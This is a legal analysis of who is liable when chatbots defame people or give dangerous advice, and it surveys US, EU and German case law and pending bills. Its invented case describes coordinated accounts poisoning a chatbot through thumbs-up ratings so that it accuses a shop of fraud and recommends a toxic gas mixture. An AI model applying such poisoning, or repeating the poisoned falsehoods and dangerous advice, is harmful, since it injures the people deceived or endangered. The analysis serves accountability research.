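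According to Primerus, a network of law firms, the judge made only a preliminary ruling on jurisdiction, for which Yeung needed only a good arguable case. The judge did not decide whether Google was liable. She then let Google appeal, hoping a higher court would clarify "this new and uneasy area of defamation law", the South China Morning Post reported. No final judgment on Google's liability appears to have followed, so the case is much weaker authority than the German one.

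### Immunity in the United States

Intermediary immunity protects an online service from liability for content that its users supply. In the United States it comes from Section 230, part of a 1996 law, which bars courts from treating a service as the "publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". The protection continues after someone complains, so a website can usually leave a user's defamatory post online without becoming liable for it.

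An information content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing content. A company that helps create a statement can therefore lose its immunity for that statement, even if a user helped too.

Courts use the "material contribution" test to decide how much help is too much. It comes from a 2008 case against Roommates.com, a website for people looking for rooms and flatmates. The site required its users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and then used the answers to decide which listings to show them. A federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, held that the site had contributed materially to the alleged discrimination and was not immune for that part of its service. It remained immune for an open comments box in which users could write what they liked. (In 2012 the same court decided that housing discrimination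 law did not cover the choice of a flatmate, so the site eventually won.)

A thumbs-up button looks more like Roommates.com's comments box than its compulsory questions, since it doesn't push anyone towards a falsehood. But Roommates.com displayed the comments as users had written them, while a chatbot writes new sentences.

Three later rulings show that a service can process users' data quite heavily and keep its immunity:

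- In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), Google had shortened a web page in its search results so that a man's name appeared right after the words "indecency with a child", which came from another case. The Sixth Circuit held that this automatic trimming was not a material contribution.
- In *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a business's star rating on Yelp, which combines many customers' ratings into one figure, was still the customers' content.
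- In *Marshall's Locksmith v. Google* (2019), fraudulent locksmiths had supplied false addresses, which search engines turned into pins on their maps. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that a neutral algorithm had merely translated other people's information.

The locksmith case is probably the closest American precedent for coordinated influence. Dishonest businesses fed false data into a system, which displayed it to everyone in a new form. Honest competitors lost customers and could not recover damages from the companies that ran the system.

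In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), by contrast, the Third Circuit held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendations. TikTok's algorithm had recommended a video of the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out, to ten-year-old Nylah Anderson, who tried it and died. The court relied on a Supreme Court ruling from the same summer, which had suggested that a platform's choices about which posts to display can be its own expression. It reasoned that the recommendations were TikTok's own speech, so they were not information provided by someone else, which Section 230 protects. The court sent the case back without deciding whether TikTok was liable for Anderson's death.

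*Anderson* seems to help the shopkeeper, because a developer also chooses what its model learns from and what kinds of answer to reward. But the court stressed that the girl had not searched for the video and suggested that it might have ruled differently if she had, and most chatbot answers respond to a question. Other appeals courts disagree with the ruling. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), for example, the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 protected the way Facebook's algorithm arranged users' posts.

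The two politicians who wrote Section 230, Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, have said that it does not cover generative AI. Courts do not have to follow their opinion, and no federal appeals court appears to have ruled on the question.

### Hosting protection in Europe

Under Article 6 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a company that stores information at a user's request (a "host") is not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, but it must act quickly once it finds out. The host loses this protection if it plays an active role that gives it knowledge of the content or control over it. Article 8 prevents governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what users post. A court can still order a protected host to remove illegal content or prevent it from reappearing.

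*Delfi v. Estonia*, a 2015 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, shows that a company can be liable for users' words even if it removes them on request. Delfi, a news website, published an article about a ferry company in 2006. Readers left 185 comments, and about 20 contained threats or abuse against the ferry company's main shareholder. Delfi deleted these on the day his lawyers complained, about six weeks after publication. Estonian courts held Delfi liable and awarded the shareholder the equivalent of €320.

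The human rights court found that the award did not violate Delfi's freedom of expression. It noted that Delfi was a commercial publisher that invited comments on its articles, that many of the comments were clearly unlawful, and that the victim would have had trouble identifying the anonymous commenters. A developer likewise invites feedback for commercial reasons, and people harmed by its model can seldom identify the users responsible. But the court permitted Estonia to impose liability without requiring other countries to do so. It also limited its reasoning to extreme comments, and a year later it ruled in favour of two Hungarian websites whose readers had posted comments that were merely offensive.

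In the EU, the more important ruling is now *X v. Russmedia*, which the Court of Justice delivered on 2 December 2025. An unidentified person had posted an advertisement on Russmedia's Romanian online marketplace, falsely presenting a woman as offering sexual services and including her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. She won at first, then lost on appeal because the judges regarded Russmedia as a mere host, according to Agence Europe's *CJEU rules that an advertising website can be held responsible*. A higher Romanian court then asked the Court of Justice for guidance.

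The judges held that Russmedia was a controller of the woman's data, meaning it shared responsibility for how and why the advertisement used them. One reason was that its terms let it copy, change and distribute advertisements for its own purposes. It could not use the hosting exemption to avoid its duties under the GDPR. Before publishing an advertisement that contains sensitive personal data, such a marketplace must check that the advertiser is the person concerned or has that person's consent.

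Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling goes. Wilson Sonsini's *CJEU Rules on Online Marketplaces' Liability for User Content Under the GDPR* (2025) says it departs from long-standing case law and introduces strict monitoring before publication. Vischer's *ECJ Russmedia ruling* (2025) argues that those who see it as the end of the hosting exemption have misunderstood the court's reasoning. Taylor Wessing (2025) takes it to mean that a platform with enough control over users' posts can be a controller of any personal data in them, not just sensitive data.

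A chatbot's developer usually has much more control over personal data than a marketplace does, because it decides what to train on and for what purpose. If the shopkeeper demanded correction of a false answer under the GDPR, the developer probably couldn't use hosting protection as a defence. The ruling is of little help to a company that a chatbot has defamed, because the GDPR protects only individuals.

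### American rulings on chatbots

In 2023, Frederick Riehl, a journalist who wrote about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint. In ChatGPT's summary, the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun rights organisation. The real complaint did not mention Walters, and he sued OpenAI for defamation.

A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in Walters's defamation suit on 19 May 2025. According to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025), the judge found that no reasonable reader in Riehl's position could have taken ChatGPT's answer as fact. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) notes that OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT sometimes gives inaccurate information, and that Riehl admitted he had not believed the answer. As a public figure, Walters also had to show "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI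 knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, and he could not.

The shopkeeper would have a better case than Walters because his customers, unlike Riehl, believed the accusation and stopped coming. He is also a private person, so in most states he would only have to show that OpenAI had been careless. That could still be difficult. The Georgia judge also found no evidence of carelessness, because Walters had not shown what a reasonable company would have done differently. The published experiments on feedback poisoning might help the shopkeeper show this if the developer had ignored them.

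Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer and Google in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In May 2025, a federal judge refused to dismiss most of her claims. The judge was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech under the First Amendment, and she let Garcia argue that the app was a defective product. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so no court decided whether the app had caused the death.

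The activist Robby Starbuck also settled his lawsuit against Meta, whose chatbot had falsely linked him to the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Meta ended the dispute in August 2025 by hiring him as an adviser on political bias in AI. Settlements may compensate the people who sued, but they don't establish who is responsible for what a chatbot says.

### German rulings on AI answers

German courts have gone further, although mostly in urgent proceedings. On 6 August 2025, a month after posting antisemitic content, Grok replied to an X user with a list of organisations it described as heavily dependent on state funding. The list included Campact, a campaign group that denies receiving any public money. In LG Hamburg (2025), the Hamburg Regional Court prohibited xAI from repeating the claim, under threat of a fine of up to €250,000.

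The court held that readers would take Grok's reply as a statement of fact, particularly because Grok describes its own answers as fact-based. It also held that xAI had made the statement its own by presenting it on Grok's account. xAI had a chance to respond but offered no evidence that the claim was true. The judges did not ask whether the claim came from training data, instructions or other people's posts. heise online's *LG Hamburg* reports a later test in which Grok correctly answered that taxes do not fund Campact, though readers could not tell what xAI had changed.

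A group of doctors brought a case against Google in a Frankfurt court over a medical answer in its search results. According to heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI*, the court refused an interim order because it did not think the error was serious enough in context. The judges left open whether the text was Google's own statement or a collection of other people's information.

LG München I (2026), decided by the Munich Regional Court I on 28 May 2026, concerns AI Overviews, the short answers that Google's AI writes above its search results. Someone searched for a publishing company's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview began with "yes" and accused the company and a related publisher of tricking customers into subscriptions. It also linked them to unrelated businesses. The first source it cited, a law firm's warning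 about those businesses, did not mention the publishers.

Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information. The court disagreed because the overview had its own wording and structure and, above all, contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google alone also controlled the algorithms that generated it. The court therefore treated the overview as Google's own statement and held that Article 6 of the DSA did not apply.

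The judges also explained why they did not simply follow the autocomplete ruling. Autocomplete proposes a question, while the overview gave an answer, which Google could compare with its sources. People can also use the internet without AI summaries. Finally, the judges worried that victims might have no one to sue if Google were not responsible, because the publishers could not sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the accusation.

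The court said that a duty to check might begin only when someone complains, but it did not have to decide this because the publishers had complained twice. It rejected the idea that Google need act only on obvious violations. A developer that received the shopkeeper's complaint would therefore have to investigate it, even if the accusation was not plainly false.

Google also said that the disputed text had disappeared after a revision through machine learning. This did not satisfy the court, because the accusations might return and Google had not signed a binding promise to prevent that. The same reasoning would apply to a developer whose retrained chatbot no longer calls the shopkeeper a swindler, because the next version might do so again, particularly if the group keeps sending ratings.

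The court was also not persuaded by the argument that people know to check AI answers. The overview was complete in itself and contained no warning that it might be unreliable. In Georgia, by contrast, warnings helped OpenAI win. The facts differed, since the only reader in that case had not believed the answer, but the two courts also seem to disagree about how far a company may rely on readers to check its answers.

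### Companies that deploy a chatbot

A company that puts someone else's chatbot on its website may also be liable for what the chatbot writes. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$800 to a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm reached a similar result on 12 May 2026 in a case against Aesthetify, a German company that offers beauty treatments. Its chatbot had wrongly described the two doctors who run the company as specialists in fields such as plastic surgery. As Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* explains, the court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct under competition law.

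Aesthetify defended itself much as a deployer might if strangers had retrained its model. It had hired another firm to build the chatbot and had supplied only accurate material. It also argued that nobody could tell whether the question, faulty training data or missing safeguards had caused the false answers. The court held that this did not matter, because Aesthetify had chosen to use the chatbot and had enough control over it. After the complaint, the company fixed the problem with a new instruction and a filter for the word "specialist". It could have added both before launch, since patients were bound to ask about the doctors' qualifications.

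A bank could not have predicted as easily that its chatbot would accuse a particular shopkeeper of fraud. But the judges thought foreseeability mattered only if the chatbot's answers were not the company's own conduct, so the bank might still be responsible. They did not decide whether a company is responsible for a false answer that a user provokes with a loaded question. An exception for such answers would concern the person asking, and might not cover a group that had influenced the model months earlier.

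Many of these decisions could still change or settle only a preliminary point:

| Case | Kind of decision | Whose statement was it? |
|---|---|---|
| Google autocomplete, Germany (BGH) | Ruling of the highest civil court | Google's, with a duty to act after notice |
| *Yeung v. Google*, Hong Kong | Preliminary ruling on jurisdiction | Arguably Google's |
| *Walters v. OpenAI*, Georgia | Final judgment of a trial court | Not decided |
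| *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Florida | Preliminary ruling, then a settlement | Not decided |
| Campact and xAI (LG Hamburg) | Interim order | xAI's |
| Doctors and Google, Frankfurt | Interim order refused | Left open |
| Aesthetify, Hamm | Full judgment, open to appeal | The deployer's |
| AI Overviews (LG München I) | Interim judgment | Google's |

The judges in the Hamm case allowed an appeal, which may give Germany's highest civil court its first chance to rule on chatbots. The judgment was not yet final in June 2026, according to CMS's *Germany* (2026).

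### Is a retrained model like a platform?

A developer can reasonably argue for limited liability when its chatbot accuses a shopkeeper only because a group sent misleading ratings, since the developer neither knew of the accusation nor wanted it. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) accepted a similar point about autocomplete when it limited Google's liability. Yelp kept its immunity even though it had combined many people's ratings into something new. Checking every possible chatbot answer in advance would also be even harder than checking every search suggestion.

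The comparison with Yelp is imperfect. A one-star review is a customer's opinion of a shop, and the shop's average rating is the same kind of opinion. When someone rates a chatbot's answer with a thumbs up, training on that rating makes the chatbot slightly more likely to produce similar sentences in other conversations.

A user may never have written the accusation. Like the simulated attacker in the experiments by Hillel and colleagues, a group could ask about the shopkeeper until the chatbot happened to call him a swindler, and then reward that answer. Section 230 protects a company from liability for information "provided by another", but here the users would have provided only questions and clicks. If their questions contained the accusation, that would help the developer, but the model would still have written the sentence that customers later read.

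The developer also makes more choices than a typical platform, such as which conversations to train on, how to filter them and how heavily to weigh ratings. Meta's researchers, for example, chose to include far more hearts in their reward model's data than users normally leave. A court could see such a choice as a material contribution if it made the false answer much more likely. That argument would be weaker against a developer that had limited each group's influence and tested for poisoning.

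How the users influenced the answer should therefore make a difference:

| How the accusation reaches the reader | Strength of the platform comparison |
|---|---|
| The chatbot repeats a user's words on command, as Tay did | Strong |
| It accurately quotes and links to a web page | Fairly strong |
| It summarises several pages in its own words | Weak in Germany, undecided in the United States |
| It writes the accusation because of earlier training on ratings | Weak, though no court has decided |

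The second row is not certain, because the Munich court might have held Google responsible even for an accurate summary of a false page. The court relied most on claims in the overview that were missing from its sources, but it also gave weight to the overview's own wording and structure.

None of these cases involved coordinated retraining. The German businessman's allegations of manipulation came closest in Europe, but they concerned a system that counted queries, and the courts did not examine who had typed them. The American locksmiths faced deliberately false data, but it appeared on a map and did not change a language model. In the chatbot cases, nobody claimed that other users had trained the false or harmful answers into the model's weights.

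The shopkeeper may not need to prove how the AI came to make the false statement. A German court can order a company to stop making a false statement without finding the company at fault. In the Hamburg and Munich cases, the people who sued only had to show what the AI had written, and the company then failed to show that the most damaging claims were true. Compensation is harder to get because it usually depends on fault. To prove fault, the shopkeeper would need the developer's records of what it knew about the ratings and when.

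## Who pays when coordinated users cause harm

New European Union rules will give a child injured by a chatbot's bad advice a good claim against the developer, even if other users' ratings caused the advice. The rules cover products marketed from 9 December 2026. They don't help a shop that loses customers because the same users trained the chatbot to repeat a false accusation about it. American law is less certain for both victims. The users are the most to blame, but they would be hard to find and probably couldn't pay.

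### An invented case

Suppose a developer releases a household assistant in January 2027 and retrains it every month on users' ratings. A supermarket chain offers the assistant in its shopping app. In February, a rival of a local shop recruits people to run 300 accounts. The recruits repeatedly ask about the shop and click thumbs up whenever the assistant falsely says it sells counterfeit goods. As a prank, many of them also reward answers that suggest mixing two cleaning products, which produces a poisonous gas. Some recruits know the accusation is false, some believe it, and others only want to see whether the trick works.

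In April, a new version gives both answers to ordinary customers. A father follows the cleaning advice, and his six-year-old daughter breathes the gas and suffers lung damage that a court values at €200,000. The shopkeeper loses €50,000 in profit. The case is plausible because a few hundred misleading ratings have shifted small models in experiments, but nobody has shown that the same method would work on a major chatbot.

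### The child's claim against the developer in the EU

The child's best claim is under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products. Her family must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless. This helps her because the developer may not have known what the 300 accounts were doing.

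Article 4 of the directive expressly includes software among products. According to DataGuidance's *EU*, the preamble treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. But the same part of the preamble excludes mere information, which gives the developer its most promising defence. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that bad advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction.

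The child's lawyers could reply that her father relied on software that wrote the advice itself after the developer had retrained it, not on a printed text. Article 7 supports them because it requires courts to consider the effect of "any ability to continue to learn" after release when they decide whether a product is defective. Their argument seems stronger, but no court has yet applied the directive to a chatbot's answers.

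A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Someone who asks a household assistant about a stain is entitled to expect that it won't tell them how to make a poisonous gas. Showing that the January version was safe would not help the developer, because the assistant was designed to learn from the public.

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect is due to software, a software update or the lack of an update needed for safety, and the manufacturer still had control. Control includes making or authorising changes, or being able to supply updates. The developer chose to train on the ratings and released the April weights, so the defence would almost certainly fail. The same would apply if the developer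 had noticed the dangerous answer and left that version running, because it would have failed to supply a needed safety update.

The developer could also try to prove that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the developer controlled the assistant. That would be difficult because researchers published experiments on feedback poisoning in 2025, and a few test questions about cleaning products might have revealed the dangerous answer before release. Countries may also exclude this defence. Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany is keeping the defence, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

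Under Article 13(1), a developer's liability for damage caused by a defective product is not reduced when the acts of third parties, here the users, also contributed to the damage. The developer must therefore pay the child the whole €200,000, and can then try to recover some of it from the users under national law.

The father's carelessness probably makes no difference either. Article 13(2) allows a reduction for the fault of the injured person or of someone for whom the injured person is responsible, and a six-year-old is not responsible for her father. If he ignored a warning on the bottle, the developer might ask him to contribute, but on the wording of the article it could not pay the child less. Article 15 also prevents the developer from using its terms of service to cap her compensation.

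### What the family must prove

The developer holds most of the evidence. Under Article 9, the developer must disclose relevant evidence once the family has presented enough to make its claim plausible, such as the saved chat and a medical report. The court can limit disclosure to what is necessary and protect trade secrets.

Article 10 then allows the court to presume some of what the family would otherwise have to prove:

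- It presumes a defect if the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the assistant broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- It presumes that the defect caused the injury if the family has established the defect and the injury is typical of it.
- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, it presumes the defect, the causal link or both, provided the family shows that what it presumes is likely.

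The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. The family needs to show that the assistant gave an unsafe answer and that the answer led to the injury, but it never has to prove why the assistant gave that answer, including whether the 300 accounts changed the weights.

The duty to disclose covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The directive does not expressly require developers to keep the weights or the ratings behind each version. If the developer has deleted the April version, a court would have to decide whether this counts as a failure to disclose.

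### Why the shop is not covered

Article 6 limits compensation to death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people do not use professionally. It does not cover lost trade on its own. Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so a shop that was a limited company could not. If the shopkeeper became clinically depressed, he might be able to claim, because personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. He could then recover income he lost through illness, but not the €50,000 he lost because customers believed the accusation.

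The shopkeeper must rely on national laws, such as defamation law, under which compensation usually depends on fault. The directive's rules on evidence do not apply to a claim under those laws.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to link a defendant's fault to an AI system's output. For systems that are not high-risk, courts would have presumed this link only if it was excessively difficult to prove. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) describes renewed calls for such a law and discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament.

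### Which assistants and countries the new rules cover

EU countries must bring their laws into line with the directive by 9 December 2026. It covers products marketed after 8 December, a date the EU corrected by one day in May 2026. Covington (2025, updated August 2026) expects the changes to lead to more claims.

Several countries will probably miss the deadline. In late summer, Reed Smith reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another 12 countries had draft laws, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands the furthest along. Seven, including France and Ireland, had taken only early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

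A person generally cannot enforce an EU directive directly against a private company. If the family lives in a country that has missed the deadline for writing the directive into national law, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. If that isn't enough, the family might be able to claim compensation from the state.

Assistants marketed before 9 December 2026 remain under the previous directive, from 1985. It does not mention software, and it lets a manufacturer defend itself by proving that the defect probably arose after the product was marketed, even if the manufacturer still controls the product. The 1985 directive could cover today's main chatbots for years. But the preamble to the new directive treats a product as newly marketed when an update or continuous learning substantially modifies it.

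Article 4 defines a substantial modification partly by reference to product safety law. Where that law sets no threshold, the modification must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a new hazard, or alter or increase an existing one. If an older assistant began recommending poisonous mixtures after retraining, the family could argue that the retraining met this test. The developer would probably reply that the assistant's performance and purpose had not changed, and that one wrong answer among millions is not enough.

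### Claims against the supermarket chain

The supermarket chain's responsibility to the child depends on how it offers the assistant:

| What the chain does | Its position under the directive |
|---|---|
| Offers the assistant under the developer's name | Distributor, liable only if no responsible company in the EU can be identified and it fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the family's request |
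| Puts its own brand on the assistant and presents itself as the maker | Manufacturer |
| Is the first to bring a non-European developer's assistant to the EU market | Importer, liable as well as the developer |
| Substantially modifies the assistant outside the developer's control and offers it to customers | Manufacturer of the modified assistant |

If both companies are liable, the family can claim the full amount from either. The companies can divide the final cost between themselves, so a chain that uses its own brand should make sure its contract with the developer covers harm from retraining.

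The shopkeeper could also sue the chain over the false accusation. A German court recently treated a chatbot's false answers as the conduct of the company that deployed it, though that case concerned advertising, not defamation. The chain may not be able to change the model's weights, but it could block answers about the shop once he complained.

### Negligence in the United States

If the same events happened in the United States, state law would govern most of the claims. The family could argue that the assistant was a defective product, but would face the same doubt about whether advice is a product. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had consulted a mushroom encyclopedia, then picked and eaten wild mushrooms, and both needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that product liability did not cover the ideas in a book. But in 2025 a Florida judge let a defective-product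 claim over a chatbot app proceed, so courts may treat software differently.

The family could also sue for negligence. It would have to show that the developer owed the child reasonable care, failed to take it and thereby caused the injury. Judge Learned Hand put the idea of reasonable care into a formula in 1947. A defendant is careless if it skips a precaution and

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose the developer could prevent the injury by testing each version for dangerous household advice, at $20,000 a year. If the chance of a $200,000 injury was 20% a year, the expected loss was $40,000 and the developer should have run the test. At 1%, the expected loss was only $2,000 and skipping the test was reasonable. These numbers are invented, and courts rarely calculate so exactly, but the result depends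 heavily on how likely the harm looked beforehand.

The developer would argue that the users' deliberate acts broke the causal link between its own conduct and the injury. Such an "intervening" cause relieves the developer of liability only if the court considers it "superseding", for example because it was extraordinary. According to the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, even a crime does not relieve a defendant who was careless because that crime was likely. A hotel that gives strangers its room keys cannot avoid liability by blaming the thief. Likewise, a developer that trains on unchecked public ratings cannot easily blame the raters if it should have expected some of them to be malicious.

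Past incidents and experiments give the family a reasonable case that the developer should have guarded against this kind of manipulation. After Tay, it was well known that strangers will try to corrupt a public chatbot, and GPT-4o showed that ratings can make a major chatbot worse even without an attack. Hillel and colleagues then poisoned small models using only ratings and told the major developers. However, nobody has documented a group doing this to a major chatbot. The available defences are also only partial, and a developer is not careless for omitting a precaution that does not exist.

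Courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not its exact details. A family harmed by dangerous household advice would not have to show that the developer could have predicted the particular mixture, because such advice is an obvious thing to test for. A false accusation against one of millions of shops is much harder to anticipate before someone complains.

American negligence law usually does not compensate strangers for purely financial losses, so the shop would have to sue for defamation or a related wrong. The developer might then claim immunity for content supplied by users.

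Even if the child wins, she may receive less than she would in Europe. In many states, some or all defendants pay only for their own share of the fault. If a jury in such a state assigned 70% of the fault to the users and 30% to the developer, the developer would pay $60,000 of a $200,000 award. If nobody could find the users, the child would lose the other $140,000.

### Bills that could settle the question

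The Trump administration says it prefers existing liability law to new AI rules. But Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, says it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do (quoted in Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

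The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle more of these questions than any other current bill. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, injured people could sue developers in federal court for defective design or failure to warn. Contracts could not waive their rights or unreasonably limit liability. A court would dismiss the supermarket chain from the case if the developer could pay and the chain had not modified or deliberately misused the assistant. The relevant section concerns harm to a "business or consumer", so the shop might have a claim too.

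The bill might also cover the 300 users. It defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates an AI system, even for personal purposes, and treats a deployer who intentionally misuses one as its developer. Read literally, this would put a user who intentionally misused a thumbs-up button in the same legal position as the company that trained the model. A court might well doubt that Congress intended this.

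The AI LEAD Act had not become law by early December 2026. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, it is unclear whether the administration will support the bill.

The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage, as a discussion draft that Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released on 2 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A false accusation against a shop might qualify. Cleaning advice that a father chose to follow fits less well, because the model only wrote the advice and he did the mixing.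 *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) also mentions civil penalties, but these normally go to the government, not to victims. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

Other proposals mainly address AI agents that act on their own. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*), but it targets harm by agents. A bill by Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy deals with hacking by agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*), so it would help neither the child nor the shop. The Trump America AI Act would help the child more, by requiring developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. It was still a discussion draft in March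 2026 (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*).

The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), filed in February, would shield a developer that publishes safety and transparency documents from liability for "critical harms" it did not cause intentionally or recklessly. A model state bill from the campaign group Future of Life Institute (2026) takes the opposite approach and treats developers as manufacturers, unless a third party has "substantially altered" the AI model. States that adopt this bill should make clear that users' ratings do not trigger the exception, because the developer changes the weights.

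### Claims against the 300 users

The users caused the harm on purpose, or at least started it, but existing law is hard to apply to them. Defamation normally involves communicating a false statement to someone else, and the users never wrote the accusation that customers read. A court could still hold them responsible for deliberately causing its publication, particularly the organiser and the members who knew it was false. The child could argue that the members who rewarded the dangerous mixture were at least negligent, since anyone who understood the scheme could see that a stranger might follow the advice.

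Computer-misuse law is a less certain basis for liability. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act bans access to a computer without permission, and in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) the Supreme Court interpreted it narrowly. The court held that a police officer who took money to search a database, against his department's rules, had not exceeded his authorised access because he was allowed to use the database. The 300 users were also allowed to press the rating button.

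The same act also bans sending information to a computer in order to cause damage without permission, and damage includes impairing the "integrity" of a program or data. In *Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union* (2011), union supporters had sent a building company thousands of calls and emails. The Sixth Circuit rejected the unauthorised access claim because the company's phone and email systems were open to the public, but let the damage claim proceed because the messages had stopped the systems from working properly. A developer could compare misleading ratings to those messages. The users would answer that the ratings didn't stop anything from working and that the developer itself chose to train on them. EU countries must also make it a crime to interfere seriously with computer systems or data "without right", which would lead to much the same argument.

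A breach of the developer's terms is easier to prove if the terms ban fake accounts or abusive activity. This mainly helps the developer, because neither victim could normally enforce the developer's contract with the users.

Conspiracy is the claim that best fits a group. In American civil law, people who agree to commit a wrong can each be liable for all the harm it causes, including harm from other members' acts that further the plan. In *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), a woman had kept the books for her partner, a burglar who killed a man during a break-in. A federal appeals court held her liable for the death, although she had not known about the killing in advance. By this reasoning, every member who knowingly joined the plan against the shop could owe the full $50,000. A member who rated only the accusation has a better defence against the child's claim, because the poisonous mixture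 was not part of that plan.

Joint responsibility also solves a problem of causation. If 250 of the 300 ratings would have been enough, any one member could truthfully claim that the model would have given the same answers without them. If every member could use that excuse, nobody would be responsible. Treating the group as a unit avoids this, because the harm would not have happened if none of the 300 accounts had taken part. Under German law, people who commit a wrong together are similarly each liable for the damage.

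Somebody must prove that the group of coordinated users caused the change in the model. Only the developer could test this, by retraining the model without the group's ratings, and the victims may not know that the group exists.

Finding the members would also be difficult. One person may control dozens of accounts, and the developer may have unlinked the ratings from the accounts before training. In the United States, the victims could ask a court to order the developer to identify them. Many state courts follow a 2001 New Jersey decision, *Dendrite v. Doe*, which requires the person suing to try to notify the anonymous users, specify what they did wrong and present enough evidence to support the claim. The court then weighs the strength of the case against the users' right to speak anonymously. The test protects critics from companies that only want to unmask them, but the shopkeeper would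 need evidence about the ratings before he could learn who sent them.

### Protest and honest mistakes

Suppose instead that the shop had failed to pay its staff, and 300 former employees and their friends gave a thumbs up to every answer that mentioned the unpaid wages. The technique and the effect on trade might be the same. But the claim would be true, so defamation would not apply, and the workers may have good reason to coordinate.

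*NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982) offers some guidance from American law. The case arose from a boycott of white-owned shops in Mississippi in which some participants used violence or threats. The Supreme Court held that the peaceful boycott was protected and that the merchants could recover only losses caused by unlawful conduct. Belonging to the group made a participant liable only if the group had unlawful aims and that person specifically intended to further them. Coordination alone should therefore not make a rating campaign unlawful. Members of the invented group who knew the accusation was false have a weaker defense than those who sincerely believed it, although carelessness about the truth can be enough for a defamation claim by a private person.

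A developer's terms could still restrict honest campaigns. The US Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids standard contract terms that bar customers from posting reviews or "performance assessments" of a company's products. It isn't clear whether the Act protects a thumbs-down rating, which goes privately to the developer as training data. A term that bans only knowingly false ratings and the fake accounts used to multiply them would leave sincere critics free to organise.

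Ordinary mistakes deserve even more protection. A customer who had the window open might give the dangerous mixture a thumbs up because it cleaned the tiles. That rating could have the same effect in training as a malicious one, even though the customer only meant to approve of the result. Few such customers could have known that their rating might change the advice other people receive, and making them pay would discourage people from giving feedback.

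### Charging whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

Because the people at fault are not the people who can pay, some legal scholars would start by asking who could have prevented the harm. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi argued that the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented an accident at the lowest cost, should bear the cost of the accident. That party then has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

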